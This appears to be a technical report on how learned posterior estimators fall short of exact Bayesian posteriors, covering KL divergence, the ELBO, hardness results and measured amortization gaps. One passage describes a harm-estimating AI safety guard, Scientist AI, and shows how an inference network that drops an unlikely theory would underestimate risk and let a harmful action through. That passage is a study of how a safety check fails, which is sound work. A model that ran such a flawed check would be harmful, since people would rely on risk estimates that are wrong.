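# Amortization gap and finite-training error in learned posterior estimators

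## Exact posteriors and the networks trained to approximate them

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior distribution gives the probability of each hypothesis given the data. Bayes' rule determines it exactly from a prior and a likelihood, but for many useful models the calculation is too long for any computer to finish. An alternative is to train a neural network, called an inference network, that takes data as input and outputs an approximate posterior in a single pass. Statisticians call this amortized inference because the network is trained once and the computation used for training is spread over all later queries. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger et al., 2026) describes it as the emerging default for fitting scientific models that researchers can simulate but whose likelihoods they often cannot compute.

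An inference network only approximates the exact posterior, because it can output only distributions from a limited family, it uses one set of weights for every input, and training usually stops before those weights are as good as they could be. The finite-training error is the total difference between the network's output and the exact posterior when training stops. The amortization gap is the part of that error that comes from using a shared network's output instead of the best distribution in the family for each input. When people act on the network's probabilities, it matters how large these errors are and whether they can be bounded without already knowing the exact posterior.

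### Bayes' rule with three theories

Suppose three theories compete to explain some observations, and someone wants to know whether a proposed action will cause harm. The prior is the probability of each theory before the observations: 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The likelihood is the probability of the observations if a given theory is true: 0.02, 0.10 and 0.05. (Likelihoods need not sum to one, since each belongs to a different theory.) Bayes' rule multiplies the two and then rescales the products so that they sum to one:

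p(θ | x) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / p(x), with p(x) = Σ p(θ) p(x | θ)

Here θ is a theory, x is the observations, and the sum runs over all theories. The divisor p(x), called the normalizing constant or the evidence, is 0.010 + 0.030 + 0.010 = 0.050 in this case.

| | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Theory 2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
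| Theory 3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Theory 1 had the highest prior probability, but its probability fell because it made the observations improbable. Theory 3's posterior equals its prior because its likelihood equals the prior-weighted average over all three theories.

The last column gives what each theory implies about the action. Averaging those figures with the posterior as weights gives the posterior predictive: 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.0462, or 4.62%. About 87% of that number comes from theory 3, which is probably false. Someone who used only the most probable theory would report 1%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes the non-agentic predictor Scientist AI, argues for averaging for this reason. When two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, ordinary training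 objectives do not penalize a learner for assigning all its probability to the other.

### Measuring the distance from the exact posterior

Suppose an inference network returns the weights 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The ratio between theories 1 and 2 is exactly right, but theory 3 has zero weight. The predicted harm is therefore 0.25 × 0.001 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.775%, about a sixth of the correct figure. The output alone doesn't reveal the mistake, because the weights still form a valid probability distribution.

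Two standard measures describe how far such a distribution q is from the posterior p. The first, total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event. For this network, the difference is largest for the event "theory 3 is true", to which the posterior gives 0.2 and the network 0, so the distance is 0.2. If the theories' harm probabilities span a range of width r, the error in predicted harm cannot exceed r times the total variation distance. Here r is 0.199, so the error can be at most 3.98 percentage points, and the network's actual error is 3.845 points.

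KL divergence, the other measure, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(θ) ln( q(θ) / p(θ) )

The divergence is never negative, is zero only when the distributions agree, and is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It also depends on the order of the distributions, because the first one supplies the weights for the average. With the network first, the divergence is 0.25 ln(0.25/0.2) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.6) = ln 1.25, or 0.223 nats. Theory 3 adds nothing to this sum because the network gives it no weight. With the posterior first, the divergence is infinite, because theory 3 has weight 0.2 and the ratio inside its logarithm has a zero denominator.

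The direction of the KL divergence therefore determines which errors are penalized most. KL(q ‖ p) heavily penalizes a network for putting weight where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for omitting hypotheses. Dropping a hypothesis of posterior probability w and rescaling the rest adds a penalty of −ln(1 − w) nats, so omitting a theory with a posterior probability of 1% adds about 0.01 nats, however catastrophic that theory's implications. KL(p ‖ q) penalizes omissions heavily and distributions that are too spread out only lightly.

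Neither number measures error in predicted harm, though. Suppose the network gives theory 3 a weight of 0.001 and shrinks the other two in proportion. KL(p ‖ q) falls from infinity to 0.88 nats, but predicted harm rises only from 0.775% to 0.794%. Now suppose the network drops theory 1 instead of theory 3 and returns 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Total variation distance is again 0.2 and the KL divergences are again 0.223 and infinity, but predicted harm is now 5.75%, which is too high. The same divergences can accompany a large underestimate or a moderate overestimate, depending on how much harm the dropped theory predicts.

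### Why exact inference is usually out of reach

With three theories, the normalizing constant is a sum of three terms. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, note that computing such a sum is practical for an unknown with K possible values as long as K is not too big. If the unknown is a continuous vector, the sum becomes an integral, which generally cannot be evaluated exactly when the likelihood contains a neural network.

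Even in simple models, computing the exact posterior can require a sum with too many terms to enumerate. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, describe a model in which each of n observations belongs to one of K clusters with unknown centres. The integral over the centres is easy for any fixed assignment of observations to clusters, but there are Kⁿ assignments to sum over, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for three clusters and a hundred observations. Bengio and colleagues give an everyday example. The probability that grass is wet given rain is easy to state, but the probability of rain given wet grass requires a sum over every other way the grass could have become wet, such as sprinklers, and over everything else the question leaves unspecified.

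Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no algorithm can avoid the long sum in general. The results concern Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and arrows, with a table giving the probability of each variable's values for every setting of the variables that point to it. It is not a neural network. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard (Huggins, 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*). The proof turns a logical formula into a Bayesian network. Some variables take random truth values, others compute the formula's clauses, and a final variable is true when every clause holds. The final variable has a probability above zero of being true exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. A fast method for all Bayesian networks would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly, and with it every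 problem in NP, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible.

Approximating the answer is also NP-hard in the worst case, as Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 for two kinds of approximation. One requires an answer within a fixed distance ε of the true probability, where ε is below one half because always answering 0.5 would otherwise suffice. The other requires an answer within a factor of 1 + ε, which is far more demanding when the probability is small. For example, the network that dropped theory 3 is off by less than four percentage points but by a factor of six. Fast randomized algorithms cannot guarantee either approximation with high probability unless NP is contained in RP, the class of problems that such algorithms can solve with one-sided error, and few theorists expect that.

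*On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993; journal version 1996) linked the problem to counting. Finding the probability that a logical expression is true in effect requires counting the assignments that satisfy it, and this is intractable even for some kinds of formula whose satisfiability a computer can check in linear time. Approximate counting is also intractable for most of the restricted cases that Roth studied. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi later showed, in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, that several common relaxations, intended to speed up inference while keeping a guarantee, are also hard.

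These are all worst-case results about a method that must handle any model. They do not imply that a particular model is hard, and plenty are easy. The best-known exception is networks of bounded treewidth, which Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag describe in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*. Treewidth measures roughly how far a graph is from being a tree, and the standard exact algorithm takes time exponential in the treewidth but only linear in the size of the network. They also prove, under a standard assumption about how long satisfiability problems take, that no algorithm can be fast on arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth. They leave open that some other structural property might make inference fast for particular classes of these networks.

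Another exception is networks whose conditional probabilities are bounded away from zero. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, point out that the hardness of approximation holds for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Without such extremes, a fast randomized algorithm can approximate the answer to within a factor of 1 + ε. Intuitively, as Huggins explains, embedding a logic puzzle requires variables that behave almost like logic gates, and a model in which every variable stays noisy has none.

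So hardness rules out a method that is fast and accurate on every model, but it does not determine how large the error is on any given model. Training in advance does not remove this limit, because a trained network of modest size is a small circuit, however long its training took. If small circuits could approximate every query about every Bayesian network, they could also decide satisfiability, which complexity theorists consider nearly as implausible as P = NP. We should therefore expect an inference network that covers a broad enough range of questions to get some of them wrong.

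### Sampling, fitting and amortizing

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), for decades the dominant approach to approximate inference, avoids computing the normalizing constant by only comparing hypotheses. In the three-theory example, the simplest version starts at any theory, proposes one of the other two at random, and compares their products of prior and likelihood. If the proposed theory's product is at least as large, the chain moves there. If not, it moves with probability equal to the ratio of the proposed theory's product to the current one's, so it accepts a proposed move from theory 2 to theory 1 one time in three. The normalizing constant, 0.050, would cancel from every ratio, so the algorithm never needs it. Over a long run, the chain spends 20%, 60% and 20% of its time at the three theories, which matches the posterior.

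That guarantee is asymptotic, meaning the samples become exact only as the run becomes infinitely long. The run length needed in practice depends on the problem. When the probable hypotheses lie in separate regions with improbable ones between them, a chain can stay in one region for a very long time. Bengio and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason to prefer a trained network.

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. One chooses a family of manageable distributions and searches it for the member q with the smallest KL(q ‖ p) to the posterior. At first sight this is circular, because the divergence involves the very posterior one cannot compute. The way out takes two lines. Since p(θ | x) = p(θ, x)/p(x), where p(θ, x) is the product of prior and likelihood,

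KL(q ‖ p) = E[ln q(θ)] − E[ln p(θ | x)] = E[ln q(θ)] − E[ln p(θ, x)] + ln p(x),

where E denotes an average over θ drawn from q. Rearranging,

ln p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p), with ELBO(q) = E[ln p(θ, x) − ln q(θ)].

The ELBO is the evidence lower bound. It contains only quantities one can evaluate, and the ELBO never exceeds ln p(x) because KL divergence is never negative. Since ln p(x) does not depend on q, changing q to raise the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount.

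For the network that dropped theory 3, the ELBO is 0.25 ln(0.010/0.25) + 0.75 ln(0.030/0.75) = ln 0.04, or −3.219. The log evidence is ln 0.05, or −2.996, and the difference is the 0.223 nats found earlier. In a realistic problem nobody knows the log evidence, so an ELBO of −3.219 could belong to an excellent approximation or a poor one. This causes much of the difficulty in checking a trained network from outside.

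According to Blei and colleagues, MCMC tends to need more computation than variational inference but has an asymptotic guarantee. Variational inference has no such guarantee because the variational family may not contain the posterior, and it generally underestimates the posterior's variance. They trace the underestimate to the objective, which is consistent with the arithmetic above, since KL(q ‖ p) gives only a small penalty when q omits parts of the posterior.

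Both methods, in their usual form, start from scratch on each new data set. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call such algorithms memoryless and observe that answering the same question twice takes twice the work. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, had described algorithms that do more computation up front so that a wide range of later queries can run quickly. Gershman and Goodman suspected that human reasoning works in a similar way, and tested this by asking people which officers in a fictional army were likely to defect. When a simpler question came before a larger one that contained it, people's answers to the simpler question predicted their answers to the larger one (a correlation of 0.28). There was no significant correlation when the larger question came first. The effect is modest, but it shows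 a drawback of reuse as well as its benefit, since an error in a stored inference carries over into later inferences that use it.

A neural network can reuse the work of inference across observations. *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022), a systematic review, explains that traditional variational inference optimizes separate parameters for each observation, while the amortized version uses one set of network weights, shared by all observations, to map each observation to its approximate posterior. The network can then handle a new observation without further optimization. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), which introduced the variational autoencoder, trains such a network by maximizing the ELBO averaged over a data set, and so avoids running MCMC for every data point.

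Other inference networks learn from simulations and minimize the KL divergence in the opposite direction. In the most common use of the BayesFlow software, the modeller draws a hypothesis from the prior, simulates data from it, and penalizes the network by −ln of the probability it gives to that hypothesis after seeing the data. In 10,000 simulations of the running example, about 5,000 would start from theory 1, 3,000 from theory 2 and 2,000 from theory 3. About 100, 300 and 100 of these, respectively, would yield the observations in question, and these counts are in the same proportions as the posterior probabilities. A network that gives theory 3 zero probability on these observations receives an infinite penalty on the last 100. In general, the average penalty equals KL(p ‖ q) plus a constant that no network can reduce, averaged over data sets according to how often the simulator produces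 them. A network can therefore have a nearly perfect training loss and still be badly wrong on a data set that the simulator hardly ever produces, as long as its penalty there is finite.

*Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026), a review, also covers networks that return only a point estimate and networks that transform a hard-to-sample posterior into a simpler distribution that ordinary samplers can handle. GFlowNets build objects step by step and learn to produce each one with probability proportional to a given reward, so they can target a posterior if the reward is the prior times the likelihood.

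The theoretical guarantee for simulation-trained networks applies to the best possible solution. The penalty just described is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the reported distribution is the true one. The exact posterior is therefore the unique minimizer, and perfect convergence gives proper posterior inference, as *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) states. Real training runs stop short of perfect convergence, and the theorem does not bound the remaining error. With MCMC, extra computation at query time can reduce error because a longer chain gets closer to the posterior, but drawing more samples from a fixed inference network only gives a more precise estimate of the network's own distribution, including its errors.

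Kühmichel and colleagues draw a related contrast for misspecification, where no hypothesis in the model describes the true process. A converged MCMC chain still returns the posterior of the assumed model, even if that model describes the world poorly. But an inference network given real data unlike its training simulations may deviate from that posterior, and its output may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

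These errors matter for AI safety because some researchers want to use an inference network as a safety device. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Scientist AI that would estimate how much a proposed action adds to the risk of harm and withhold the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The paper's safety argument excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. A predictor that had lost theory 3 would be making such a mistake. With a 1% limit on predicted harm, for example, it would allow an action whose probability of harm, on the available evidence, is 4.62%.

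## The separate errors in a trained network's posterior

When a trained network's answer differs from the exact posterior, the remedy depends on the cause. Longer training helps if training stopped too early, but not if the network's outputs cannot take the posterior's shape. Even a network that matches the posterior exactly can give a poor answer if the posterior is based on too little data or a wrong model.

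### The approximation gap and the amortization gap

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, divide the error into two parts. For a given input x, let p be the exact posterior and q the distribution that the network outputs. Let q* be the member of the allowed family with the smallest KL divergence to p, chosen for this x alone. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q* ‖ p) + [KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p)]

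The approximation gap, KL(q* ‖ p), is positive whenever the family does not contain the posterior. The bracketed expression is the amortization gap, which cannot be negative because q belongs to the family and q* is its best member. The network that dropped theory 3 could have output any three weights summing to one, so its approximation gap was zero and its entire 0.223-nat error was amortization gap.

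The amortization gap is easier to measure than the approximation gap. Since ln p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p) for every q, the amortization gap equals ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q), which doesn't include the unknown log evidence. Anyone who has the model and the network can therefore estimate it by refitting q separately for each input. The approximation gap is ln p(x) − ELBO(q*), which requires the log evidence. Cremer and colleagues estimate the log evidence by taking the larger of two lower bounds, so their estimate tends to be too low. If the refitting stalls before it reaches q*, the calculation counts some of the amortization gap as part of the approximation gap.

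### Two meanings of "amortization gap"

Cremer and colleagues evaluate the network with whatever weights it has when training ends. A large amortization gap in their sense could mean that the network is too small or that training was too short. Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, separate these causes. They study models of how drugs act in a population of patients, in which an encoder (the usual name for the inference network in a variational autoencoder) takes one patient's measurements and outputs a Gaussian over that patient's individual parameters. Writing q_best for the encoder's output at its best possible weights, their decomposition is

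ln p(x) − ELBO(q) = [ln p(x) − ELBO(q*)] + [ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q_best)] + [ELBO(q_best) − ELBO(q)]

They call these differences the variational family gap, the amortization gap and the optimization gap. Their "amortization gap" covers only what the encoder cannot represent, while Cremer and colleagues use the term for the last two differences together. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) also uses the narrower meaning, attributing the gap to the limited expressivity of the amortized function.

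Here "amortization gap" has the broader meaning, which includes both a capacity part, ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q_best), and an optimization part, ELBO(q_best) − ELBO(q). The network produces q_best when it has the best weights, meaning those that give the highest average ELBO over the inputs it is meant to handle. Other weights may give a higher ELBO on a single input, so the optimization part is guaranteed to be non-negative only on average.

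A third usage comes from work on prior-data fitted networks, which take a whole data table as input and predict a missing entry. Researchers train them on artificial tables drawn from a prior. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) uses "amortization error" for the entire distance between the network and the exact posterior predictive, averaged over the training prior. The paper splits this error into approximation, estimation and optimization errors. Estimation error arises because training uses a finite number of examples, and the weights that fit those examples best are not quite the best weights overall. In this report's terms, estimation error belongs to the optimization part, even though longer training on the same examples would not remove it.

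| Term used here | Cremer and colleagues | Rohleff and Schropp | Hülskamp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation gap | Approximation gap | Variational family gap | Part of approximation error |
| Capacity part | Part of amortization gap | Amortization gap | Part of approximation error |
| Optimization part | Part of amortization gap | Optimization gap | Estimation and optimization errors |
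| Finite-training error | Inference gap | Inference gap | Amortization error |

The last column matches terms by role, but their values are not equivalent because Hülskamp and colleagues measure KL(p ‖ q) and compare predictions instead of distributions over hypotheses.

### A Gaussian model with exact gaps

A small model makes the capacity and optimization parts easy to compute. N(m, v) denotes a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. An unknown quantity z has prior N(0, 1), and a measurement x of it has distribution N(z, 1) given z. The exact posterior is N(x/2, 1/2), whose mean is halfway between the prior mean and the measurement. The marginal distribution of x is N(0, 2), so x² averages 2.

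Suppose an encoder can output any Gaussian, so the approximation gap is zero. If it outputs a Gaussian with mean m and the correct variance of 1/2, the KL divergence of that Gaussian from the posterior is (m − x/2)².

If the encoder must output the same mean for every x, its best choice is 0, which leaves an error of x²/4 nats, or 0.5 nats on average. All of this error is the capacity part, so more training cannot reduce it.

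An encoder that outputs a mean of ax, for some slope a, has an error of (a − 1/2)²x² nats. With a = 1/2 it matches the posterior for every x, so the capacity part of the error is zero. Suppose training starts at slope 0 and stops at 0.4. The remaining error is 0.01x² nats, which averages 0.02 nats and belongs entirely to the optimization part. Training has removed 96% of the initial error at every input, but at x = 10 the initial error was 25 nats, so 1.0 remains. There the network outputs a mean of 4 when the posterior mean is 5, and it assigns a 24% probability to z exceeding 4.5 when the correct figure is 76%. Under the model, fewer than two measurements in a trillion would fall that far from zero, so the error there barely affects the average loss.

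In this example the gap equals the squared error in the mean. Rohleff and Schropp prove a similar relation for their models. Once the encoder's output is close enough to the best one, the sum of the capacity and optimization parts lies between two constant multiples of the squared distance between the two outputs. The distance therefore shrinks only as the square root of the gap, so a hundredfold smaller gap brings the output about ten times closer to the best one. A persistent encoder error can also distort the drug model fitted alongside the encoder, and their bound on that distortion is also proportional to the square root of the gap.

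### A family that cannot represent correlation

The approximation gap appears when the posterior has a feature that no member of the family can reproduce. Many encoders output a factorized Gaussian, which treats the unknowns as independent. But data often determine the difference between two unknowns much better than either one alone, which makes the two strongly correlated in the posterior.

Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, work out the best factorized fit to a correlated Gaussian. For two unknowns with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the fit with the smallest KL(q ‖ p) has the right means but gives each unknown a variance of only 1 − ρ². The cost is

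KL(q* ‖ p) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.9 this is 0.83 nats, and each fitted variance is 0.19 instead of 1. A nominal 95% interval for the first unknown contains it about 61% of the time. The fitted variance is a tenth of the true variance for the sum of the two unknowns and nearly twice the true variance for their difference.

Minimizing KL(p ‖ q) instead keeps both variances at 1 and ignores the correlation, and the gap is again 0.83 nats. The same gap can therefore occur with intervals that are far too narrow or with intervals for each unknown that are exactly right.

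The number can be even less informative when there are many unknowns. Margossian and Saul consider a Gaussian in which every pair of unknowns has the same positive correlation. As the number of unknowns grows, the approximation gap per unknown falls to zero, but every reported variance approaches a fixed fraction of the true variance, which is one tenth when the correlation is 0.9.

The division between the two gaps also depends on which family the designer declares. An encoder that outputs exactly the best factorized fit above has an approximation gap of 0.83 nats and no amortization gap. If the designer then allows every Gaussian but the encoder's output stays the same, the total error is unchanged, but the approximation gap becomes zero and the amortization gap becomes 0.83 nats.

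### Capacity limits that a larger network does not remove

The constant encoder fails because its output ignores x, and a larger network that did not receive x would fail in the same way. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, call this kind of error the conditioning gap, which occurs when an encoder receives only part of the input on which the posterior depends. They treat it as separate from the approximation and amortization gaps. Under the definitions used here, it belongs to the capacity part because it remains even with the best weights.

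Six of the seven sequential models that Bayer and colleagues list have encoders that omit relevant inputs. Several estimate a system's state at each moment from past observations alone, although later observations also carry information about it. The omission is harmless if the missing input adds no information to what the encoder already receives, as when the current observation fully reveals the state.

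When the part of the input that the encoder doesn't receive affects the posterior, all inputs that agree on the part it does receive must still share one output. Training on KL(q ‖ p) pushes that output toward a normalized geometric mean of their posteriors. This mean is close to zero wherever even one of the posteriors is, so the shared output can be much too narrow. In the Gaussian model, an encoder that receives none of x is pushed toward N(0, 1/2), but the correct distribution without x is the prior, N(0, 1), which has twice the variance.

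Training on KL(p ‖ q) does lead to the prior. The average error is then ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats, which equals the information that x carries about z. Similarly, *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* explains that when a network first compresses the data into a few summary statistics, the compression raises the average logarithmic penalty by the amount of information about the unknowns that the summary loses.

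In *Amortized Variational Inference: When and Why?*, Margossian and Blei (2023) ask more generally when any function exists that could close the gap. They consider data sets in which each observation has its own unknown, and an encoder maps each observation to a distribution over that unknown. Equal observations get the same output, so the gap can close only if their best distributions are also the same. This holds when the unknowns are linked only through parameters common to the whole data set, as in a standard variational autoencoder. In one such model, the encoder needs only three learned numbers to match the best separate fit for every observation, however many there are.

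In a time series, by contrast, the best answer for one observation may depend on its neighbours. In some models, giving the encoder the previous observation as well is enough to close the gap. Margossian and Blei show that extending the encoder's input in this way cannot close the gap in general for hidden Markov models, where each unknown state depends on the one before it.

A network's architecture can impose a similar limit. Neural processes, which predict an unknown function from a set of observed points, often average their encodings of those points, and this loses information about how uncertain the posterior should be. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) shows that, in a one-dimensional case, the part of the amortization gap due to wrong variances shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed points. In the same case,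 that part shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² if the network also averages products of the encoded features.

### Inputs unlike the training inputs

The average error depends on which inputs are included. Suppose someone trains a flexible encoder for the Gaussian model on 100 measurements. There is about a 63% chance that all of them lie between −4 and 4. If they do, an encoder that outputs a mean of x/2 in that range, −2 below it and 2 above it would have the lowest possible training loss. Its average error over all measurements from the model is about 0.0004 nats, roughly one-fiftieth of the error of the straight line with slope 0.4. But at x = 10 its mean is 2 instead of 5, and its error is 9 nats, compared with 1 nat for the straight line.

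*Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (Zhang, Hayes and Barber, 2022) defines this kind of error for variational autoencoders as the amortization gap, averaged over the data distribution, of an encoder that gives the best answer in the family for every training input. A richer family does not remove this error, because it improves the fit to training inputs without constraining the output anywhere else. Adding capacity may even make it worse. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that too small a set of encoders raises the error on training inputs, while too expressive a set harms performance on new ones.

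Training on fresh inputs generated by the model removes the problem of a small fixed training set, and Zhang and colleagues base their remedy on this. The approach helps less with inputs that the model rarely generates, such as x = 10 in the Gaussian example.

Inputs can also lie entirely outside the training distribution. For example, a prior-data fitted network trained on tables of up to 1,024 rows is never trained on longer ones. Hülskamp and colleagues give these inputs a separate error term because the training objective does not constrain the network there. Its output depends on its architecture and on how well the patterns it learned extend to the new case.

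### Errors in the exact posterior itself

All of the errors above are measured relative to the exact posterior, which can itself be far from the truth, for example when data are scarce. In the Gaussian model, suppose we predict a second measurement from the first. Someone who knew z would predict N(z, 1), but the exact posterior predictive is the wider N(x/2, 3/2). The average divergence between them is ½ ln(3/2), or 0.20 nats. Hülskamp and colleagues call this the context error, and it doesn't involve the network. After n measurements, the context error is ½ ln((n + 2)/(n + 1)), which is 0.04 nats for ten measurements and 0.005 for a hundred.

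The encoder with slope 0.4 adds only 0.007 nats to the prediction error on average. For a typical input, scarce data therefore causes much more error than stopping training early. At x = 10, however, the encoder adds 0.33 nats, while the context error is still 0.20 nats.

More data does not fix misspecification, because no hypothesis in the model is right. Suppose the measurement noise in the Gaussian example has variance 4 instead of the model's 1. After 100 measurements, the exact posterior's 95% interval contains the true z only about 67% of the time. Further measurements do not improve this, because the posterior narrows as if the variance were 1. Its predictions of new measurements stay at least 0.81 nats from the true distribution, however much data arrives.

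Some researchers use the word "misspecification" more broadly. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) calls a model misspecified if the distribution of the data it generates, averaged over its prior, differs from that of the real data. By that definition, a wrong prior is enough to make a model misspecified, even if one of its hypotheses is exactly right. The paper uses "simulation gap" for a mismatch between real data and a finite set of simulations, which can occur even when the model is correct.

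Misspecification also increases the network's own error, even though the network and the posterior it approximates stay the same, because it produces more inputs that were rare in training. With a noise variance of 4, x² averages 5 instead of 2. The encoder with slope 0.4 then has an average error of 0.05 nats instead of 0.02, and the encoder that levels off at 2 has an average error of about 0.026 nats instead of 0.0004.

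An estimate can therefore be close to the exact posterior without being close to the truth, and vice versa. If the noise variance really is 4, the correct posterior mean is x/5. At x = 10 that is 2, while the exact posterior of the assumed model has a mean of 5. The encoder that levels off outputs a mean of 2, which is correct only by accident, since the encoder is 9 nats from the posterior it was supposed to match. If the noise variance were 1, the same output would be badly wrong.

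Hülskamp and colleagues combine these errors in one formula for a network used on real tasks. Let λ be the share of real tasks that one could obtain by reweighting the training prior. The expected log loss, beyond that of someone who knew each task's true distribution, is

coverage + λ (amortization + context + transport) + (1 − λ) off-support

Coverage is the error due to misspecification, which would be 0.81 nats in the example above. Amortization is the network's whole distance from the exact posterior predictive, averaged over the training prior. Transport corrects for tasks being more or less common in real use than in training, and it is positive when real use favours tasks on which the network does poorly. Off-support is the additional error on tasks that the prior cannot produce. The transport and off-support terms can be negative, so a low overall error on real data does not mean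 that the network is close to its posterior. Of the five terms, training on the prior directly controls only amortization.

### Which remedies work on which errors

"More data" can mean more training examples for the network or more observations about the question at hand, and the two help with different errors. The table shows the effect of each remedy with everything else held fixed.

| Error | Richer family | Larger network | Longer training | More training examples | More observations |
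|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation gap | Vanishes if the family contains the posterior | No effect | No effect | No effect | No general effect |
| Capacity part, with all relevant input available | No general effect | Can vanish | No effect | No effect | No general effect |
| Capacity part, with relevant input missing | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains unless they supply what is missing |
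| Optimization part, from stopping early | No general effect | No guarantee | Usually shrinks | No general effect | No general effect |
| Optimization part, from too few training examples | No general effect | Can grow | Can grow | Shrinks | No general effect |
| Error on inputs unlike training inputs | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee | Shrinks if they include such inputs | Can grow |
| Scarce data | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Shrinks toward zero |
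| Misspecification | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Remains |

In practice the remedies overlap. A richer family usually adds trainable parameters, and Cremer and colleagues found that these parameters also reduced the amortization gap. Expanding only the encoder addresses fewer of the errors. In a drug-modelling setting much like Rohleff and Schropp's, *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently expressive encoder can make the amortization gap negligible, but that the error from restricting outputs to Gaussians generally remains.

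More observations reduce the context error by making the exact posterior more accurate, but if they also make the input longer than any in training, the network's output may move further from that posterior.

Longer training has the weakest guarantee of the remedies that target the network. In the Gaussian example, the average loss has a single minimum, so gradient descent with a suitable step size brings the slope as close to 1/2 as desired. A large network's loss lacks this simple shape. In theory, estimation error falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of training examples, but Hülskamp and colleagues point out that optimization error is not guaranteed to fall similarly with a larger model or a longer run.

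## How large the errors are in trained networks, and what reduces them

In current networks the error is often small on average but varies greatly between inputs. In October 2026 Hülskamp and colleagues compared prior-data fitted networks with long MCMC runs on the same prediction problems. When a network had at least 1,024 known rows, the 10% of inputs with the largest errors accounted for more than 80% of the total divergence. Older measurements on variational autoencoders come from smaller systems, but they separate the approximation gap from the amortization gap, which makes it clearer which remedy reduces which error.

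### Gaps measured on images in 2018

A variational autoencoder trains its encoder together with a second network, the decoder, which gives the probability of an image for any values of the unknowns. Cremer and colleagues used 50 unknowns per image and three data sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a simplified version of CIFAR-10's colour photographs.

They estimated ln p(x) from two lower bounds, one from annealed importance sampling and the other from reweighting 5,000 samples from the approximate posterior. Annealed importance sampling starts with samples from the prior, moves them toward the posterior through 10,000 intermediate distributions, and averages the weights accumulated along the way. To check how far its bound might fall below the true value, they generated artificial images from the trained model. The latent variables that generated each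 image are an exact sample from its posterior, so running the procedure backward from them gives an upper bound. The upper and lower bounds from annealed importance sampling were within 0.1 nats of each other for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and within 1 nat for CIFAR. This check applies to real images only to the extent that they resemble the artificial ones.

To find the best Gaussian for an image, they ignored the encoder, started from the prior's mean and variance, and adjusted both by gradient ascent on the ELBO for that image alone. They stopped once ten successive checks, 100 steps apart, showed no improvement. This was so slow that they used only 1,000 training images from each of the first two data sets and 100 from CIFAR. They repeated the exercise for models with a more flexible family, which passes a Gaussian through learned transformations so that the result can be correlated or have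 several peaks. The gaps are in nats per image:

| Data set | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Factorized Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 2.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Factorized Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 6.35 |
| CIFAR | Factorized Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |
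| CIFAR | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | 43.72 |

If the error were spread equally across the unknowns and only the means were wrong, the Gaussian encoder's means would be off by a third of a posterior standard deviation on MNIST and by 1.4 standard deviations on CIFAR. On CIFAR the amortization gap is by far the larger part, and would remain so even if the log evidence were off by 1 nat. On MNIST the two parts are too close in size to rank.

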